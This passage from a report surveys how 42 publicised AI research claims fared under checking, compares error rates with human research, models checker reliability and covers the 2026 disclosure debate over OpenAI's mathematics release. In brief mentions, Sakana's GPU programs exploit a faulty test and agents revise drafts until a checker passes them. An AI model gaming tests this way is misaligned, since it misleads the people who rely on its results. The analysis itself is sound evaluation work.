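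| Navier–Stokes with a force | Sep 2026 | Mathematics | Lean, specialist reading; Clay institute, provisionally | 3 days | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| Faster 3SUM | Oct 2026 | Mathematics | Rewriting; two theorists | Before release | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| 722 manuscripts | Oct 2026 | Mathematics | Lean, specialist reading; Buzzard and others | 1 day for three | Open | Open | Unchecked | Undecided |
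| Yang–Mills existence | Oct 2026 | Mathematics | Specialist reading; five outside experts | Weeks | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Nov 2026 | Mathematics | Lean; Sutherland, Rubinstein and others | 1 day | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| VP ≠ VNP | Nov 2026 | Mathematics | Lean, second proof; a rival company | Same day | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| Gluon formula | Feb 2026 | Physics, weather | Calculation; claimants only | — | Open | Open | Unchecked | Undecided |
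| Hurricane tracks | 2026 | Physics, weather | Later events; US forecasters, Lowry | Months | Yes | — | Yes | Confirmed |
| A-Lab's 41 compounds | Nov 2023 | Materials | X-ray re-analysis; Leeman and colleagues | Over 2 years | Partly | Partly | Unchecked | Narrowed |
| GNoME's 2.2 million crystals | Nov 2023 | Materials | Specialist reading; Cheetham and Seshadri | Months | Partly | Partly | Unchecked | Narrowed |
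| MatterGen's compound | Jan 2025 | Materials | X-ray re-analysis; Juelsholt | About a year or more | Partly | Partly | Unchecked | Narrowed |
| 44% more materials | Nov 2024 | Materials | Specialist reading, inquiry; MIT | 6 months | Open | — | Unchecked | Withdrawn |
| ART enzyme system | Sep 2026 | Biology | Specialist reading; biologists | — | Yes | Open | Smaller | Undecided |
| Borrowed phage tails | Feb 2025 | Biology | Literature search; New Scientist | 1 month | Yes | Partly | Smaller | Narrowed |
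| Liver fibrosis drugs | 2025 | Biology | Specialist reading; O'Reilly | Not recorded | Partly | Partly | Unchecked | Narrowed |
| Leukemia drugs | Feb 2025 | Biology | Cell tests; claimants only | — | Open | Open | Unchecked | Undecided |
| Ripasudil for vision loss | May 2025 | Biology | Cell tests; claimants only | — | Open | Partly | Unchecked | Undecided |
| Halicin | Feb 2020 | Biology | Laboratory tests; two other groups | About a year | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
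| DDR1 inhibitor | Sep 2019 | Drugs | Specialist reading; Walters and Murcko | Months | Yes | Partly | Unchecked | Narrowed |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Feb 2020 | Drugs | Trials; public bodies | 9 months | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| Rentosertib | Nov 2024 | Drugs | Trial; developer only | — | Open | Yes | Unchecked | Undecided |
| Zasocitinib | By 2026 | Drugs | Trials; developer only | — | Open | Yes | Smaller | Undecided |
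| DSP-1181 | Jan 2020 | Drugs | Trial; developer | Not recorded | Open | — | Unchecked | Withdrawn |
| EXS-21546 | By 2023 | Drugs | Trial; developer | Not recorded | Open | — | Unchecked | Withdrawn |
| BEN-2293 | By 2023 | Drugs | Trial; developer | Not recorded | No | — | Unchecked | Withdrawn |
| REC-994 | Sep 2024 | Drugs | Trial; developer | 8 months | No | — | Unchecked | Withdrawn |
| AI paper passes peer review | 2025 | Computing | Blind review; workshop referees | Before release | Yes | — | Unchecked | Confirmed |
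| Faster GPU code | Feb 2025 | Computing | Re-running; users on X | Days | No | — | Unchecked | Refuted |
| Kosmos's discoveries | Nov 2025 | Computing | Specialist reading; mostly co-authors | — | Open | Open | Unchecked | Undecided |

Only three of the 42 claims were plainly wrong, while 11 were partly or entirely not new. In 36 cases, the evidence for what the AI contributed depends on the claimants' own account.

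### Results by field

| Field | Confirmed | Narrowed | Withdrawn | Refuted | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Physics, weather | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Materials | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Biology | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Drugs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Computing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
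| All | 17 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 42 |

In mathematics and cryptography, 13 of the 17 settled claims were confirmed (76%). In materials, biology and drugs, it was two of 13 (15%).

Some of that gap probably comes from better models. Twelve of the 13 confirmed claims in mathematics and cryptography date from 2026, while every settled claim in materials, biology and drugs dates from 2025 or earlier. Four of those settled claims also involve drugs that failed or stalled in trials, as most drugs do. There are too few claims to separate the effect of the field from the effect of the year.

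Outsiders or the claimants settled 12 of the 33 claims before the announcement or within a week after it. All 12 were in mathematics, cryptography or computing. The corrections to A-Lab's claim took more than two years, which is not unusual for a published paper. Steen, Casadevall and Fang reported in 2013 that retracted biomedical papers were retracted an average of about 33 months after publication.

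### What went wrong and what caught it

The next table gives one main cause for each of the 16 claims that were narrowed, withdrawn or refuted, though some had several. For example, A-Lab's claim appears under "already known", but the critics also thought the team had misidentified many of its powders.

| Main cause | Specialist reading | Literature or database search | Laboratory re-analysis | Trial | Calculation | Lean | Total |
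|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wrong result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Overstated AI authorship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Different question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncheckable data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 16 |

"Wrong result" includes all four dropped drugs, although the DSP-1181 and EXS-21546 trials never showed whether the drugs worked.

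Lean can catch errors and still have a count of zero, because claimants usually run it before an announcement, and a proof it rejects then never becomes a public claim. The table also excludes answers to the wrong question that claimants discard before publishing, such as the 50 that the Aletheia team found.

Specialists caught more of these problems than anyone else, mostly by recognizing earlier work. Bloom knew the Erdős literature, and Walters and Murcko knew ponatinib's chemical structure. A claim in a field with few specialists may go unchallenged longer because nobody recognizes the earlier work.

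### Other ways of counting

The totals depend on how one treats batches and companies' own corrections.

| Method | Claims | Confirmed | Narrowed | Withdrawn | Refuted | Undecided | Confirmed share of settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row per announcement | 42 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 52% |
| Four mathematical batches counted by item | 786 | 25 | 10 | 19 | 1 | 731 | 45% |
| Without the four drugs that developers dropped | 38 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 59% |
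| With three more Erdős problems | 45 | 17 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 47% |

The second method counts the ten Erdős problems, the six First Proof answers, Astra's ten results and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts individually. Undecided claims then make up 93% of the total, and nearly all of them are manuscripts from a single release. Counting GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals individually as well would make all the other claims in the table a negligible share of the total.

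The by-item count classes two of the ten Astra results as narrowed, because of missing credit, and eight as confirmed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error remaining in any main theorem. The assessments varied in depth, and three of the ten chapters had only one each. A reviewer of another chapter, on how large certain convex shapes can be, thought the written proof was too compressed to verify in full, although OpenAI had also released a Lean version.

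The third method excludes cases in which a developer ended its own drug program. These involved no outside critic, so they are better evidence about companies' candor than about independent scrutiny.

The last method adds Problems 281, 397 and 1026. Feng and colleagues list them, along with Problem 333, as AI-assisted results that people announced as new and then found in earlier work. Counts also depend on when they were made. *From Solvers to Research* reports five apparently new answers from Aletheia instead of four, presumably because it used an earlier version of the paper by Feng and colleagues.

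All these methods give a trivial result the same weight as a famous one. A confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as one claim, the same as the confirmed solution to Problem 728, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as open but minor.

### Claims and attempts missing from the count

Famous claims attract the most checkers, but volunteers kept a less selective record for the Erdős problems, a public wiki of AI contributions maintained until June 30, 2026. *From Solvers to Research* reports 86 wiki entries in which an AI system worked with little human help and nobody knew of comparable earlier work at the time. Someone later found such work for 25 of them (29%). This percentage is not a failure rate, because the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified answers and does not record how many problems people tried.

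Leaving undecided claims out of a percentage assumes that they would turn out like the settled ones. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that followed up on undecided claims in papers written by several AI research systems. Within a fixed budget, the auditors could not verify 172 of the records they checked for the comparison systems. They then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence. It found support for 113 (66%), classified 34 (20%) as having drifted from the evidence, and could not settle the other 25.

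Verdicts can also be mistaken or contested. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how reviewers objected to a formula in Astra's proof about quantum games, then withdrew the objection because the error was their own. The formula used a bar over a symbol to indicate the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers read the formula as being about success. In another case, five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to Erdős Problem 1051. Four accepted it, and one thought a step was not rigorous enough. Feng and colleagues report that the group still disagreed after discussing it.

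The largest gap is missing information about failed attempts. Suppose a company announces that its model has solved 12 open problems in geometry. Readers would judge the model differently if they knew it had tried 15 problems rather than 1,000.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) accounts for all 100 conjectures in one such test. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, estimating that it had at least a 50% chance of solving each. Eight already had solutions, although the model had listed five of those as open. The researchers excluded another five, including one whose statement left out a necessary condition. The model appears to have solved about 12 of the remaining 87 (14%), since 75 of the original 100 were still open at the end.

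Larger searches produce more answers to check. *Bolzano* (2026) reports 3,800 automated attempts on open questions taken from research papers, and says people still have to assess the mathematics the system produces.

### Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts

The three withdrawals, 0.4% of OpenAI's collection, set only a floor on the share of manuscripts with fatal errors.

The number of manuscripts that specialists have read closely would be a better denominator, but nobody has published it. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, and roughly 432 of the 722 had no Lean code. The three withdrawals would give an error rate of 0.7% if specialists had read all 432, but 6% if they had read only 50, including those three. Even the 6% would not be a reliable estimate for the unread manuscripts, since specialists probably start with the most important or most suspicious ones.

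The count also depends on what qualifies as an error. All three withdrawals came from the same wrong sign, so they could count as one mistake. Including the 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised would instead raise the share to 2.4%, although not every revision repaired a proof.

OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems, and the ones the model failed to solve affect how many errors to expect in the collection, though they are not themselves errors in it. Suppose the model really solved 350 problems and OpenAI's checks wrongly approved 1% of the answers to the other 3,650. About 37 wrong answers would get through, making up 9% of the approved answers. If OpenAI had posed only 700 problems and the model had solved the same 350, the same checks would let through three or four wrong answers, or 1% of those approved. A company with more failed attempts to filter out therefore needs more accurate checks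 to keep the same error rate.

### Error rates in human research

People also publish false and unoriginal results. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers that authors or administrators had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv between its founding in 1991 and September 2024. That was about 0.5% of the roughly 2.6 million papers the server held by then. Critical errors accounted for 6,018 withdrawals, or about 0.2% of all papers.

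OpenAI's 0.4% looks similar, but its manuscripts had been public for only about five weeks when Buzzard counted three withdrawals, and they had received far more attention than an ordinary preprint. Many human papers have been online for decades with few readers. Rao and colleagues also report much higher withdrawal rates for some branches of mathematics, such as 8.0% for differential geometry and 4.7% for combinatorics, compared with 1.3% for machine learning. The mathematics figures warrant caution because they are surprisingly high next to the overall rate.

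The reasons for withdrawing arXiv papers differ more clearly from the problems with publicized AI claims. Critical errors were the most common reason on arXiv, and few authors withdrew a paper because its result was not new. Prior work was the most common problem among the AI claims.

Journals retract even fewer papers. Richard Van Noorden reported in Nature in 2023 that the retraction rate had recently passed 0.2%, or one paper in 500. Like withdrawals, retractions depend on someone noticing a problem and an author or editor acting on it.

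Researchers find many more problems in replication studies because they choose the papers in advance and repeat the experiments whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did. In 2021 Errington and colleagues reported that they had planned to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers and had completed 50. The median effect in replications of positive results was 85% smaller than in the originals.

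These figures don't show whether AI claims hold up better or worse than human research, since AI claims look much worse against some of them and somewhat better against others. The 52% for AI claims covers famous announcements and counts missing credit and earlier discovery as failures, while the replication studies tested only whether an effect appeared again. The fields also differ, and mathematicians do not replicate theorems the way psychologists replicate experiments. A fair comparison would take random samples of AI and human claims from the same field and year and have them checked by people who did not know which were which.

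## How much checking a research agent's result needs before it is used

Most people who want to use a research agent's result cannot repeat all the work behind it. They can decide how much to check by considering which claim they depend on, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much of the work has been released by whoever made the claim.

A mathematician who uses a theorem in another proof needs it to be true, but it doesn't matter if someone else proved it decades ago. A prize committee also needs it to be new. A company considering buying the agent may not care about the theorem, and wants to know how often the agent succeeds and how much help it had.

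| Use of the result | What has to be true | Check to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a theorem in another proof | The theorem is correct as stated | Lean files that compile, and a specialist who has read the formal statement |
| Quoting a number from an agent's paper | The described experiment produced that number | Re-running the code and tracing the number to its run |
| Spending a year on a follow-up experiment | The effect is real and nobody has explained it already | A second laboratory's measurement and a literature search |
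| Building a device from a predicted material | The compound exists and has the stated structure and properties | X-ray data and property measurements on a fresh sample |
| Treating patients | The drug helps people more than it harms them | Randomized trials that a regulator has examined |
| Buying the agent | It will do as well on the buyer's own problems | A count of failed attempts, and a test on problems whose answers the seller has never seen |

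Suppose an agent has rewritten a company's billing software to run faster, and an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version contains a serious mistake. A review would cost $500 and catch 95% of such mistakes. If a mistake would cost the company $2,000, the review prevents an average loss of $190 (10% × 95% × $2,000), so it isn't worth $500. If a mistake would cost $200,000, the review prevents an average loss of $19,000 and is worth doing. A check is worth even more when a mistake could spread before anyone notices it, as happened when two of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts used the same flawed construction.

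Some claims need more disclosure than others. A complete Lean proof can be checked with almost no information about how the AI found it. Checking a claim about an experiment requires the raw data, and careful reading cannot replace them. When outsiders cannot see the data, as with the paper that MIT disowned, the sensible choice is to wait or repeat the experiment.

### What a checker lets through

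Suppose a research agent writes 4,000 drafts, of which 10% are right. A person or program checks them and passes 95% of the right drafts and 5% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented.

| Stage | Right drafts | Wrong drafts | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |
| After one checker | 380 | 180 | 68% |
| After a second, independent checker | 361 | 9 | 98% |
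| After a second checker that shares half of the first one's blind spots | 361 | about 95 | 79% |

The first checker judges 95% of the drafts correctly, yet almost a third of the drafts it passes are wrong, because nine in ten of the drafts it receives are wrong. To judge how far to trust what a checker approves, people therefore need to know both its accuracy and roughly how often the agent is right before checking. Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a real example, since only 32% of the gradable answers its built-in checker passed were correct.

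The second checker in the third row is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, so it passes 5% of the remaining 180 wrong drafts, or nine. In the last row, half of those 180 contain a kind of error that neither checker can detect, so all 90 of them pass, along with four or five of the others. Using two copies of the same language model is likely to give results like those in the last row, while using two different kinds of check comes closer to the third. For example, Lean catches faulty steps in a proof, and a specialist who reads the formal statement catches a misread definition.

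Adding a checker also means rejecting more correct drafts. Together, the two checkers reject 39 of the 400 correct drafts, about one in ten. This hardly matters if the agent can easily produce more drafts, but it would matter if one of the 39 was the only proof of an important theorem.

A check is also less reliable when an agent can revise its work until it passes. Suppose the agent may send the first checker up to ten versions of each draft and stops when one passes. If each version of a wrong draft has an independent 5% chance of passing, 40% of the wrong drafts will eventually get through. About 1,440 wrong drafts then pass along with nearly all 400 right ones, so the share of passing drafts that are right falls from 68% to 22%. Research agents often work this way, which is how Sakana's GPU programs came to exploit a faulty test. A developer can limit the damage by keeping a final check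 that the agent never sees while it works.

To use this arithmetic on a real checker, someone has to measure its error rates. They could take 200 proofs that experts have confirmed, insert a mistake into half of them, and count how many correct proofs and how many flawed ones the checker passes. The inserted mistakes should resemble the ones the agent makes, because a checker that finds every missing minus sign may still pass a proof that answers the wrong question.

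### AI systems that review AI work

AI reviewers could save a lot of expert time, but only if they can tell good work from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal, then asked models to pick the preferred one.

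Guessing would score 50%. The team estimated that an experienced researcher would score 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported that two newer models scored close to 50% and that Astra scored lower.

These results do not show that newer models are worse judges. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about ten percentage points, so models of equal ability could easily score 50% and 60%. The test also measures agreement with experts' opinions about work that nobody had done yet, and the experts may have been wrong about some of it. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar skill on 1,099 machine learning proposals, which would reduce the margin of error to about three points.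 Its labels also come from people's opinions, in this case conference reviewers' soundness scores.

Even so, a reviewer at the level of the best August score would be little use as a filter. Choosing between two proposals is a different task from passing or failing one, but as an illustration, a checker that passed 60% of correct drafts and 40% of incorrect ones would pass 240 correct and 1,440 incorrect drafts from the 4,000 above. The share that is correct would rise only from 10% to 14%. Requiring eight independent checkers of this quality to agree would raise it to about 74%, but only about seven of the 400 correct drafts would pass.

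Models do much better when an experiment gives them a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in other models. Across ten faults, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt among 24 experts.

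In both studies, a benchmark or an experimental result soon exposed a bad idea, but the TASTE judges had no such feedback. An AI reviewer is therefore most useful for questions with definite answers, such as whether a reference exists, the code runs, or a number comes from the experiment the paper describes. People still have to decide whether the experiment was sensible, and they should not rely on a model's approval of a paper's text alone. The AI reviewer that rated Claude Code's papers highly could not detect where they differed from the agent's files.

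### What outsiders need to see

Each kind of disclosure helps to answer a different question:

- Prompts and full transcripts show how much people steered the work.
- A list of failed attempts lets outsiders calculate a success rate.
- The amount of computing shows whether others could afford to do the same.
- Code and data let others run the analysis again.
- Access to the model lets outsiders repeat the original question and try new ones.

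Mathematicians made several public requests of this kind in 2026. The Leiden Declaration, whose authors object to announcing results without a paper, came out in June. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that it had 16 authors and more than 130 signatories at publication and makes recommendations to individual researchers, organizations, governments and companies. Thousands of mathematicians have since signed it. The declaration reserves credit for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

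Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a letter on September 11 called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They consider understanding the real goal and solving a problem only a proxy for it.

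András Juhász of Oxford disagrees with that emphasis. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but should not leave problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. He sees the goal as increasing public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both.

The medalists' letter led indirectly to the most detailed set of requests. OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says the members receive no money and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits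 what they say in public.

On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It gave no details, so mathematicians could not check the results until OpenAI published them 15 days later.

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (September 29, 2026) distinguishes papers that a responsible mathematician fully understands from papers that nobody understands yet. In the first case, the mathematician should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. The second case calls for much more disclosure. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the release on October 6, that it drew on this advice. It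 followed some of the requests more closely than others.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| The model's name, the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | An unnamed internal model, with prompts and summaries for ten results |
| The time taken and the estimated cost of each result | Estimates of computing use, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
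| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Statistics on about 4,000 attempted problems |
| Lean proofs where possible, and a clear statement of what remains unchecked | Lean code for fewer than half of the papers, with more promised |
| A thorough literature search and readable papers | A commitment to improve citations and exposition in future releases |
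| A repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository that OpenAI runs, with rules for revising and citing papers |
| Money for human study of the results, which existing nonprofits should distribute | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |
| No testing of advanced problems on closed models | Continued testing |

The detail about the prompts comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Ten results are less than 3% of the 372 problems. For the rest, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's staff gave the model hints, as they did in the First Proof test in February.

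Leech and colleagues also show why AGMAI asked how OpenAI chose its problems. OpenAI reported progress on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems, or about 9%, and says it fully solved 63% of those 372. It had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. The model is unlikely to have become that much worse in a few weeks, so the difference probably reflects harder problems or a different way of counting. Readers can't compare the two rates without knowing which problems each one covers.

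Individual researchers can disclose their use of AI much more briefly. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) suggests that they list what the tools did, such as searching the literature, looking for counterexamples or repairing a proof. Readers learn less from the product's name, because one person may use a chatbot to polish sentences and another to find the main idea.

### Why OpenAI kept testing its closed model

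AGMAI's members said at the outset that they did not endorse testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, and asked companies to stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined this request but said it had followed the group's advice on publication.

OpenAI's reason is that it wants to give scientists its most capable tools and is working to release the model responsibly. It says it has to evaluate its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop such tools faster.

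This is a good reason for some testing. A company cannot know whether a model is safe or useful to release without trying it on hard problems, and a model that can find new mathematics might also find new ways to break encryption. But OpenAI could have learned what its model can do from far fewer than 4,000 open problems, or from recently solved problems that were not in the model's training data. Testing also did not require the company to announce the results before anyone understood them.

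Once a company has the results, though, keeping them secret would be worse, because mathematicians might spend years on problems the company had already solved. AGMAI accepts this, since it asks companies that produce significant results to release them as soon as possible. The remaining disagreement is mainly about access. According to Alonso's *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), the group wants mathematicians to have equitable access to the technology, so that science does not split into those with the best models and those without them.

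### Whether anyone can refute claims about a closed model

Some claims include both a result and the assertion that a model reasoned its way to it. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if evidence could show it to be false. Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that claims about the reasoning of commercial models do not meet this standard.

Suppose a company says its model invented a new argument about prime numbers. A critic suspects that the model learned the argument from an obscure 1974 Russian paper. She cannot search the training data, so she cannot show that the paper was there. She cannot see the conversation, so she does not know whether an employee suggested the main idea. She can ask the model the same question, but the company may have updated it since the original run. The company has not listed its failed attempts, so she cannot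 judge whether the success was typical or lucky.

Mossel adds that a model's output can mislead people even when nothing in it is false. If the output describes a search that found no earlier proof, the user may announce the proof as new. He would therefore accept a reasoning claim as scientific only if the claimant published the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model, and every prompt and response that led to the discovery. He considers the data the most important and the transcript the easiest to provide. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models, but Mossel notes that no major commercial language model comes with its training data.

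The usual reply is that mathematicians do not need to know where a proof came from. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) lists as one of its principles that the requirements for correctness and verifiability are the same whatever tool someone used. A proof that passes Lean's checks would be just as valid if the model had copied it. Mathematicians can accept this principle and still ask who deserves credit. Thom, for example, is one of the mathematicians who want to know whether OpenAI's model benefited from their private chats.

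The two positions are compatible because they concern different claims. The Riemann hypothesis is true regardless of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge is a separate question, which matters for predicting what the model will do next but not for using the theorem.

Mossel's argument is strongest for a claim about a single result. Even there, outsiders can sometimes refute a claim of originality by finding an earlier source, as they did within hours for Erdős Problem 333. Outsiders can better test a model's general ability, because they can write new problems and keep the answers secret. First Proof and *TheoPhysEval* both used unpublished problems. Mossel himself suggests comparing how well models answer questions about old and newly derived knowledge.

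He also cites a study in which models did much worse on school math problems after researchers changed the names and numbers, which he treats as evidence that the models were retrieving answers instead of reasoning. That study tested much older models, and retrieval alone cannot explain the most important results of 2026. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a model could have copied, though the model may have borrowed many of the ideas in its proof, as human mathematicians do.

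### Too many papers and too few reviewers

Every procedure above needs people to do the checking. If a specialist needed 40 hours to read each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts properly, reading them all once would take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. Some manuscripts would take far longer than 40 hours. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that journals can take years to review a long technical paper. Its author, Melissa Lee, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems. As a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin" because it was so hard to follow.

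Preprint servers have the same problem on a larger scale. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the main server for mathematics and physics, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the server's staff called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

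The preprint server's limit of two papers per author did not reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that they rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time. The limit affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and does not address growth in the number of submitters. It also restricts a careful researcher with three good papers but not someone with two bad ones.

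The proof assistant Lean can do much of the checking in mathematics, but not in other sciences. Cornelio and colleagues point out that scientists have no agreed set of axioms for nature from which a computer could check a claim. Quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not consistent with each other.

Universities could increase the supply of reviewers by rewarding the work. A young mathematician who spends six months checking and explaining an AI-generated proof may now have little to show a hiring committee. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss these changes in research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that academic incentives recognize more types of scholarly work. Checking and explaining AI-generated proofs could be one of them.

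In the meantime, reviewers have to choose what to read. They can leave routine checks to software and start with the results that other work depends on, but they should also read some papers at random to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. If specialists read 60 of the 722 manuscripts at random and found no fatal errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all 722 had one. At 40 hours per manuscript, that would take 2,400 hours. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% had a fatal error, they would need to read about 230. Both sample sizes assume that the readers never miss a fatal error.
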